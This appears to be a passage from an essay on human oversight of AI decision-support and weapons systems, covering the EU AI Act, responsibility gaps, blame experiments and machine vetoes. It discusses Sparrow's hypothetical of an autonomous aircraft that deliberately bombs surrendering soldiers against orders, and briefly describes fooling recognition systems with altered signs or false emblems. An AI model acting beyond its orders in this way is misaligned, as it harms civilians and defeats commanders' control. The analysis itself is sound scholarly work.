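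Another reply is that officers may make worse decisions without the system. AlgorithmWatch found almost nobody who thought that Spanish women would be safer without VioGén. Green's test allows for this, because an agency could justify a system by showing that it improves on existing practice. If the agency had no evidence that officers correct the system's errors, it would still have to stop claiming that they do.

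Institutions can neglect their duties too, which is a harder problem for Green. British police forces are supposed to audit 1 percent of their retrospective facial recognition records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number, while seven had not appointed an auditor. The UK's data regulator found that London's police did not refresh training for live facial recognition or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Moving responsibility up to institutions helps only if someone outside the agency can refuse permission.

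### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a middle course. It treats many police and border uses as high-risk, including software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
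- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties require more than human approval, but Green's objection still applies. The Act names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it, which doesn't ensure that they catch errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Wilson and colleagues complain that the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear.

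A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In the London trials, roughly 14 of 30 false alerts got past one operator. If a second operator had judged independently and equally well, about six or seven would have got past both. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake. Two operators would also reject more genuine matches than one.

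EU or national lawmakers can waive the AI Act's requirement for a second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to a stop or an arrest. A separate rule in the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims.

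Article 14 may not cover VioGén. The Act lists predicting who will become a victim as a high-risk use, but it applies only to AI systems, and Eticas describes VioGén as a simple statistical tool that would become AI if the ministry added machine learning. A cruder system could therefore be exempt from oversight requirements that apply to a more sophisticated one.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It does not cover Maven when an army uses it to select targets, but it would cover the same software if a police force used it to find suspects. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, though a government may be tempted to describe border surveillance as national security.

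The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. The EU's large migration and border databases must comply by the end of 2030.

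## Who bears responsibility when a supervised system errs

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to appoint competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but it leaves open how much blame an overseer deserves for an error they fail to catch. Christen and colleagues show how hard this can be to decide with a version of their stadium example that ends badly.

The software picks a park as the crash site because its data show few people there. The operator, preoccupied with the recommendation and rushing, doesn't check who is in the park, and the strike goes ahead. The local kindergarten is holding its annual garden party there, and many children die. Christen and colleagues expect people to blame the operator, who could hardly have second-guessed the system.

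The software was right that the park held fewer people than the other sites. The choice was bad only if the deaths of many children are worse than the deaths of a larger number of other people, a question the operator never considered. It is also unclear from the example whether the operator had time to check the camera view. An operator who skipped a usable two-second check deserves some blame, but one who had no time to look deserves very little.

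### The responsibility gap

If the operator is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, developed this possibility into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could know the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some systems act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can foresee or control.
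3. The systems cannot be responsible themselves.
4. So for some of the harm these systems do, nobody is responsible.
5. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such systems.

Matthias argues for the first four steps, and Sparrow adds the last two.

In Matthias's account, an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the user because it describes what the machine will do. No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning while it works. Some systems learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of the design. Matthias does not think supervision solves the problem if the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. For example, software might diagnose lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could verify every diagnosis, but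 if one were available, nobody would need the software. Similarly, a stadium operator who could predict the drone's path unaided would have little use for a system that predicts it.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and it has since learned from its own experience. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

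Sparrow thought that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem until the speed of battle made approval impractical. But a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. In Sparrow's example, an AI system interprets a fighter's sensor data and shows the pilot icons for friendly and hostile aircraft. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the death that follows. The people who review targets in Maven are in much the same position.

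### Replies to the argument

Armed forces usually reject premise 2 as it applies to the commander. They hold that whoever sends a weapon into action accepts the risk that it will go wrong, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons of 2007, but not for machines that really choose their own targets.

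The reply seems strong for present systems. Even if a commander cannot control which building a system hits, they decide whether to expose people to the risk. A commander who knew that the crash-zone software relied on census data and used it on market day anyway is to blame. But if the risk was reasonable and the commander was unlucky, accepting the risk is not a good reason to blame them.

A second reply is that institutions can answer for the harm. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. The argument also contradicts premise 2, because people who each lack full control may have enough of it between them. The approach suits the Minab strike, which officials attributed to many small failures. An army can compensate families and repair a database, and that may do more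 to prevent another such strike than punishing one officer. However, each person's share of responsibility can become so small that no individual faces consequences.

Some philosophers reject premise 3. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that AI systems can be blameworthy. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025), the philosopher List suggests that AI systems might be responsible in the way that organisations are. Holding AI systems responsible would fill the responsibility gap in theory, but it would also make it easy for an army or a manufacturer to shift blame onto the system.

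The last reply is that no troubling gap exists. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) argues that if a weapon is not a moral agent, there are only two possibilities. Either people in the causal chain knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently, or the harm was a genuine accident. In the first case those people are responsible, which contradicts premise 2. In the second nobody is responsible, but on this view that is not a moral problem, which contradicts premise 5. One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

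Some errors are predictable in total but not individually. Suppose an army knows that a system picks the wrong target once in 1,000 strikes, and uses it for 10,000 strikes. The army should expect about ten wrong strikes, though nobody can say which ones they will be. Whoever approved the system accepted those errors in advance and can be asked to justify the decision. They are responsible for the policy that made such deaths likely, even though there may be nobody to blame for a particular death.

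### Three kinds of responsibility

People disagree partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) distinguishes three, drawing on the philosophers Watson and Shoemaker. Suppose an officer approves a recommended strike on a building that the database lists as a barracks, but the building is actually a clinic.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | In the mistaken strike |
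|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who deserves blame or punishment | The officer, if they should have known the record was old and had time to check it |
| Answerability | Who can explain and justify the decision | The officer can explain the approval, but perhaps not why the system recommended the building |
| Attributability | Whose values the decision expresses | Perhaps those of whoever let the software recommend targets without a recent photograph |

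Different people can be responsible in different senses. An officer may be unable to explain a system's recommendation and still deserve blame for relying on it carelessly.

Most writers on the responsibility gap are concerned with accountability, but Zeiser thinks decision-support systems mainly threaten attributability. An attributability gap arises when a tool's built-in values strongly influence a decision and the user has not endorsed them. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter follows software that ranks job applicants, without knowing how it weighs experience against a commitment to diversity. Even if the software's values happen to match the recruiter's, the decision isn't fully the recruiter's own, because the recruiter had no insight into the software's values.

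Designers could show users the values built into the software, let users adjust them, or limit the software to describing the situation. Zeiser warns that even descriptions can weaken a person's ownership of a decision. At the stadium, a map that shows only how many people are at each site encourages the operator to minimise the number of deaths. The operator may then treat a child's death and an adult's death as equally bad without having decided that they are.

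### Blame for the nearest human

Somebody may receive full blame for an error even if nobody deserves it. Christen and colleagues worry that supervisors will become "moral scapegoats" for the mistakes of AI systems. They suggest that some might see this as a moral harm to accept in exchange for better decisions overall.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same danger in older technologies. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

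Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

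The way regulators certify machines can have the same effect. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Elish, quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), points out that no certification covered the interaction between the pilots and the automation. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the terms of its own certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the same pattern in current AI, for example when a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe drug and people blame the nurse who failed to catch it.

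A person in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Kozlovski argues that naming a safety driver or an engineer as the responsible person would not be enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because that person also needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act.

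If the operator at the park had no time to look, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the procedure and decided to rely on it. Someone planning security for the match could also have asked the city days earlier which events were planned nearby.

### Whom ordinary people blame

The philosopher John Danaher predicted a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot even though nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), using a story based on Sparrow's. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In half the versions the pilot was an experienced human, and in the other half it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one version, then rated on seven-point scales how wrong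 the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

The researchers recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. The table gives the differences in moral responsibility as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

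| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible when sending the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI flew the aircraft. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was above the middle of the scale. They were mostly willing to hold a machine morally responsible, although Sparrow had assumed that people would balk at this. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending a person, though still less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. Participants therefore seem to have shifted some of the blame they withheld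 from the AI to its commander.

This supports Danaher's prediction that people look for someone to blame. But nobody in the story approved the AI's choice of target, so it provides little evidence about a supervisor who only confirms recommendations. The bombing was also a deliberate crime, unlike the park strike, which was a mistake. Kneer and Christen used a single story, and all three countries are rich democracies. In the drone experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, participants rated the AI's responsibility well below the middle of the scale.

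A newer study, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the supervisor's position. In it, 274 people monitored an autonomous delivery drone through ten critical situations. They had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject every option. A simulated AI let them choose from all six actions, four, two or only one, depending on their group. In the last round, every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience a failure.

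Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option also made better decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI had left them only the correct action. They could have rejected it, but across all groups, people rejected every option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. An operator who can only confirm or refuse may therefore be part of a more accurate system but feel less responsible for what it does.

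Participants with one option did not compensate by holding the drone's developer more responsible. In Kneer and Christen's study, by contrast, participants blamed the general more when they blamed the AI less. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because participants in the first judged their own responsibility, while those in Kneer and Christen's judged characters in a story.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) links blaming an AI to believing it has a mind. A manufacturer that presents its product as a thinking agent might therefore deflect blame from itself.

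These studies can test claims about what people believe and how they are likely to react. An army could use them to anticipate which of its staff the public will blame after a bad strike. But they cannot establish who deserves the blame. If most people hold an AI pilot responsible, they may be right, or may misunderstand what the AI is. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the desire for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame.

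### Crimes, commanders and states

If soldiers had brought the drone down on the park during a war, a court would apply different rules to decide the responsibility of the operator, the commander and the state.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge. The most relevant crime would be launching an attack while knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. An operator who believed the park was nearly empty did not know this, so even a careless mistake would probably not be a war crime before that court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians, which might cover an operator who confirmed every site without looking. In a police operation, national criminal law would apply instead, and many countries punish negligent killing, so a careless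 police operator could be prosecuted.

*Command responsibility* makes military commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or under the Rome Statute should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Devitt adds that commanders are morally responsible only if they are free from coercion and able to foresee the consequences of their decisions.

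This rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot form criminal intent, and an operator who confirmed its choice in good faith may not have committed a crime either, so the commander may not be liable under it. The operator isn't the software's commander in the legal sense, since the rule concerns authority over people. A prosecutor could still charge the commander for their own decisions, such as ordering an attack they knew would cause clearly excessive civilian deaths. Proving what the commander knew would be difficult if everyone had relied on the software.

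States can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Christen and colleagues mention two rulings that partly conflict on when a state answers for the actions of others. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The court held that this support was not enough to make the abuses American acts. For that, the United States would have needed *effective control* over the specific operations in which the abuses took place.

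In 1999, the Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower standard in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. For an organised armed group, it required only *overall control*. The state must support the group and help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, but it need not direct each one. The tribunal was deciding whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for holding a state responsible for a group's actions.

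The overall control and effective control tests concern a state's control over an armed group, not a person's control over a machine. A state cannot use them to disown its own soldiers, whose official acts count as acts of the state. If the army brings down the drone, the state is responsible for the strike even if the operator had no real control over the software. The tests would matter if a state gave targeting software to a militia. Supplying the software would resemble arming the contras and would not be enough by itself under either test. If the state also used the software to help plan the militia's campaign, that might establish overall control, but effective control would require evidence about the particular strike.

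These rules are therefore hard to apply to an operator who only confirms recommendations. The operator is the last person to act before the harm, but may lack the knowledge that most war crimes require. The operator's good faith can also weaken the case against the commander. The state, however, can break its duty to take feasible precautions even if nobody intended to harm civilians. A court deciding whether checking the park was feasible would need to examine how the state had designed and staffed the defence, as well as what the operator did in the last few seconds.

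## Having the AI check the human

It is hard to fairly blame an operator who only confirms the software's choices, because the software has chosen before the operator starts to think. Christen and colleagues propose reversing the roles. In their Configuration C, the stadium operator picks a crash site without a recommendation, and the AI system steps in only if it detects signs of stress-related mistakes or a clearly wrong choice.

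Christen and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. One is that human errors may be easier to foresee than an AI system's, as in their lunar lander experiment, so checking the human could work better than checking the machine. The other is moral. Configuration C keeps a person in charge at the operative level, where actions lead to people's deaths. That person makes the moral choice and can fairly be blamed for it, which reduces the risk that supervisors become scapegoats for a machine's mistakes.

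The experiment supports the first reason only indirectly, because people did the predicting. In configuration C an AI system has to do it, and nobody in the experiment tested that. Christen and colleagues recognise the problem and make it the first of four preconditions:

- The AI system must predict human mistakes at least as well as people do.
- Protocols must settle what happens after the system objects, so that it is clear who is responsible.
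- The check must reduce the operator's stress and uncertainty, even though it gives the operator more to take in.
- The veto should prevent obvious errors, and someone must decide when a person may override it.

### The park with the roles reversed

Christen and colleagues apply configuration C to the kindergarten party scenario. This time the operator checks who is in the park, sees the children, and decides to bring the drone down somewhere else, where more people will probably die. The AI system intervenes and recommends the park. The operator then makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it.

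The machine gives the same bad advice as before. It still counts people without accounting for who they are, so it treats the operator's moral judgement as a mistake. The operator now looks at the park and forms a view before hearing the advice, which is an improvement, but the example assumes that the operator looks. A rushed operator could choose the park from the same population map, and the system would not flag the choice.

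Even an operator who has seen the children might give way. Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first, and most reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Among those who did, average confidence was 48.9 out of 100 before the robot spoke and 48.4 after they adopted its answer, so they seem to have given way without being persuaded. The operator at the park has better evidence than a fading memory of a photograph, and so should find it easier to resist, but also has less time.

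### A warning, an overridable veto and a binding veto

Christen and colleagues describe the machine's role as consultancy with veto power, but in the park example it only makes a recommendation. Three arrangements fit their description, and they differ most when the operator has no time to respond.

| Kind of check | When the system objects | If the operator does nothing more | Who has the last word |
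|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The operator's choice stands | The drone comes down at the operator's site | The operator |
| Overridable veto | The system blocks the choice until the operator insists | The defence waits, or uses a fallback set in advance | The operator, if there is time |
| Binding veto | The system blocks the choice | The defence waits, or uses a fallback set in advance | The system, on that site |

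Hospitals already use a similar distinction. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes a "soft stop", which usually only requires a doctor to acknowledge an alert, and a "hard stop", which blocks a dangerous order. Some hard stops let the doctor continue after a significant extra step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

The extra step required to override an alert matters a great deal. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a prompt about blood-pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease and found that doctors overrode it more than half the time, many for sound reasons such as wanting to measure the blood pressure again. By contrast, when one hospital system made doctors telephone the laboratory to order a duplicate test, they overrode only 3 percent of the blocks, according to *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate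 Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*. Most duplicate tests are probably unnecessary, so the rate may be low because the blocks were right, but it may also be low because doctors dislike making telephone calls. According to the same article, alerts that interrupt work can delay treatment.

At the stadium, an override that requires a telephone call would be close to a binding veto. Under a binding veto, the operator who had seen the children could not keep the drone away from the park if the system rejected every other site. Christen and colleagues say that the person in configuration C remains free to act against the AI, so their moral argument works only for a warning or for a veto that the operator can override in time.

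### When a check reduces errors

Suppose there are two options, one right and one wrong, and the operator always switches when the system objects. Let *e* be the share of decisions the operator gets wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the system detects, and *f* the share of correct decisions to which it wrongly objects. Without the check, the error rate is *e*. With it, the error rate is:

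*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the system misses, and the second is the good decisions it spoils. The check therefore reduces errors only if:

*es* > (1 − *e*)*f*

This is the same as requiring that more than half of the system's objections be right.

| Operator's error rate | Errors detected | False-alarm rate | Errors per 1,000 without the check | With the check | Objections that are right |
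|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 100 | 110 | 47% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 100 | 65 | 64% |
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 20 | 53 | 25% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 20 | 14 | 62% |

In the first row, the system corrects 80 errors but spoils 90 good decisions. Halving the false alarms makes the same system useful. A check that helps a mediocre operator can harm a very good one, as in the third row, because a very good operator makes few errors for it to catch and many correct decisions for it to spoil.

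By this standard, the first precondition is far too weak. Suppose an AI system predicted human failures as well as the students in the lunar lander experiment did when they knew a person was flying. It would catch 66 of 100 errors but spoil 272 good decisions, so an operator who always deferred to it would make about 306 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 100. Such a system would help only an operator who was wrong more than about 31 percent of the time.

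Operators do not always accept the AI's objections. If they accept the same share of right and wrong objections, the check has a smaller effect, but it helps or harms under the same condition. A harmful check can become helpful only if operators accept right objections more often than wrong ones. In the first row, an operator who accepted 60 percent of the right objections and 20 percent of the wrong ones would correct 48 errors and add 18, leaving 70.

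The stadium case is more complicated because it has several crash sites, so an operator who rightly abandons a bad site may pick another bad one, and one who wrongly abandons a good site may find another good one. Errors also differ in seriousness. A system that prevented a few disasters but caused many slightly worse choices could be worth having even though it increased the number of errors. But the park case shows that this trade-off is hard to calculate, since the operator and the software rank the outcomes differently.

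### Whether people can use the objections

The best recent tests of AI systems that review human decisions come from medicine. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the actual treatment. In 491 of the cases, the physicians also compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which the model had influenced.

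The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. They overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. On tests and prescriptions, the recommendations were about equally likely to bring a plan closer to the physician's own decisions or take it further away. The workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought it closer.

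This is close to what the condition above predicts. About half of the objections were right, and the people receiving them could barely tell which ones. The physicians' decisions are an imperfect standard, but laboratory tests also showed mixed results. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative.

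A larger trial in Kenya had nearly the opposite problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without an AI checker. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the checker's most serious alerts and rated 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of these cases and partly followed it in another 57.3 percent. The experts considered 71.6 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

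Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the checker and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the checker (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval included 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Failures were rare even without the checker, which left little room for improvement.

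The experts may also have rated the alerts too highly, because they judged from written records. In Nigeria, academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans that the model had influenced, while the physicians who had met the patients saw little difference. A language model can make a record look more thorough without improving the decision. An army that tested an AI checker by having officers read decision logs could overrate it for the same reason.

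The clinical officers ignored much of the advice that experts considered good, and participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments accepted worthless advice, so the two trials and the experiments don't support a simple prediction that people will give way. Both groups had trouble using the machine's objections well, and reversing the order of decisions did not solve this.

### How a check changes the person it checks

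The calculation also treats the operator's error rate as fixed. Professional sport provides unusually good evidence that the rate can change, because cameras record where each ball went even when nobody disputes the official's decision.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis officials' calls before and after players gained the right to have the Hawk-Eye camera system review them. For balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, once review was possible, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often when the ball was out and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often when it was in.

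Almog and colleagues suggest that officials preferred the mistake that was less awkward to correct. If the machine reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over, but if it reverses an "out" call, the official has already stopped play and has to decide whether to replay the point, which can start a second argument. There was no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their errors. Over a wider band of 100 millimetres, their first calls were slightly more accurate with review, though the difference was not statistically significant.

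Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, a player may challenge the call, and the machine's ruling is final. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,974 games, in which players challenged 8,447 calls and the machine reversed 53.6 percent of them. Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so this figure is not the umpires' error rate across all calls.

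Umpires' strike zones moved closer to the machine's, but their calls became no more consistent than earlier trends predicted. For the most common fastball, umpires wrongly called strikes on 25 percent of pitches just outside the strike zone, down from an average of 41.9 percent in earlier seasons. Their error rate on pitches just inside it stayed at about 15 percent. After a call was overturned, umpires adjusted further during that game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment in the next one. The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so the review system may not have caused the whole change.

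A stadium operator might likewise learn which crash sites trigger an objection from the software and avoid them. This is useful training if the software's standard is sound. But if the software only counts people, operators who want to avoid a recorded dispute may stop considering who those people are. The software would then raise fewer objections, and the commander might take this as proof that decisions had improved.

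### Sending disagreements to someone else

The weak point in both trials was that people had to judge the machine's objection to their own decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an alternative in which a human and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides. The paper reports that this method improved accuracy over AI advice across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including medical diagnosis and predictions of rearrest.

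The first row of the earlier table shows why this could work. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system would miss 20 of the operator's errors and disagree with the operator 170 times. A second person who got 10 percent of those disputed cases wrong would add 17 errors, for a total of 37 instead of 110. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so 10 percent is optimistic. But the arrangement would still produce fewer errors than the unchecked operator as long as the second person got fewer than 47 percent of them wrong.

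This needs another trained person and enough time to consult them. It would suit the review of a target list days before an attack better than the last seconds of a drone's flight.

A less demanding option is to let operators ask for help when they are unsure. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulated a person who works through each case alone and consults an AI system only if still uncertain. Results improved when the person's and the system's strengths were more complementary, though the simulation did not account for the extra work. A person who is confidently wrong never asks for help, which weakens this option as a safeguard. An early version of the Kenyan checker also waited for requests, and clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The organization running the clinics redesigned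 it to run in the background.

### A machine that takes the controls

Fighter aircraft have a much more forceful check. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or because tight turns have drained the blood from their brains. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a steep turn and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground.

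Pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017). Its designers ranked its duties in an order that addressed the pilots' concerns: first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and last to prevent a collision. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms did most to win their trust.

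The designers achieved this by measuring when an intervention would annoy a pilot. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The system waits beyond that point and acts just before the last moment when a hard climb would still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between the two moments the "nuisance budget". By the time the system takes over, a conscious pilot who meant to recover would almost certainly have done so.

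Earlier systems that only warned the pilot had not solved the problem, because they gave too many false alarms and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Pilots can switch it off and, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, override it.

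Auto GCAS is the best evidence that a machine can safely overrule a person, but its task is unusually well suited to automatic override. No pilot wants to hit the ground, and the system can predict a collision from physics and a map, without inferring from the pilot's behaviour that stress is affecting their judgement. At the stadium, every available choice may kill someone, and the operator may have a good reason for a choice the software flags as wrong. The designers of Auto GCAS also worried that pilots who trusted it too much might fly more aggressively, which would cancel some of the benefit.

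### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a machine overrules people based on bad data. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when readings from a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

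MCAS was a simple control rule and did not use AI. Boeing designed it mainly to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, so it was not a check on pilots' decisions in Christen and colleagues' sense. But it had the power such a check would need, and pilots turned out to be less able to override it than they were supposed to be. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know what they were fighting. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, but apparently could not turn the manual wheel against the air pressure at that speed.

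Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and never pushes the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling back. A stadium system would need similar safeguards. It should not veto a site based on a single population map, and the operator should practise overriding it at the speed of a real attack.

### Weapons that decline to strike

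*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes a narrower, binding check. A human would choose the target, but the weapon would abort the attack if it recognised an unexpected protected object or behaviour, such as a red cross or a signal of surrender. Designers could also program in the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.

Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with more ambitious designs, especially the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". The governor would judge whether an attack was permissible under the laws of war, including whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate. Galliott and Scholz think such reasoning is likely to introduce fatal errors. Their weapon would recognise only a few things it must not hit, and could never start an attack that a person had not ordered.

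An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that armed forces could expose it by comparing marked sites with the Red Cross's records. But there would be no time for that comparison when a missile is seconds from impact, so the missile would probably spare the store the first time. They also let the weapon refuse an attack only when it detects an object the targeting staff did not expect. If the staff had already examined a false emblem and cleared the attack, the weapon would proceed. This makes false emblems less useful to the enemy, but it also prevents the weapon from stopping a commander who knowingly attacks a real hospital.

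Someone could also alter a symbol so that the software fails to recognise it. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and an image classifier read every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team showed the same signs to a system that first located each sign in the scene, and that system recognised them all. Galliott and Scholz conclude that the danger is smaller than it seemed but call for more research.

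Their proposal avoids the main difficulty of the stadium case because wrongly holding fire is usually a safer mistake than wrongly firing. A weapon that wrongly spares a lawful target can return later, but if the stadium's defence wrongly rejects every crash site, the bomb reaches the crowd.

The school in Minab presumably carried no protected emblem, so such a weapon would probably have needed a list of schools to recognize it. A list drawn from the targeting database would have repeated the database's error, since it recorded the site as a military facility. A check adds most when it uses information that the original decision did not, and a list from an independent source, such as a current civilian map, might have stopped the missiles.

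### Whose authority the veto carries

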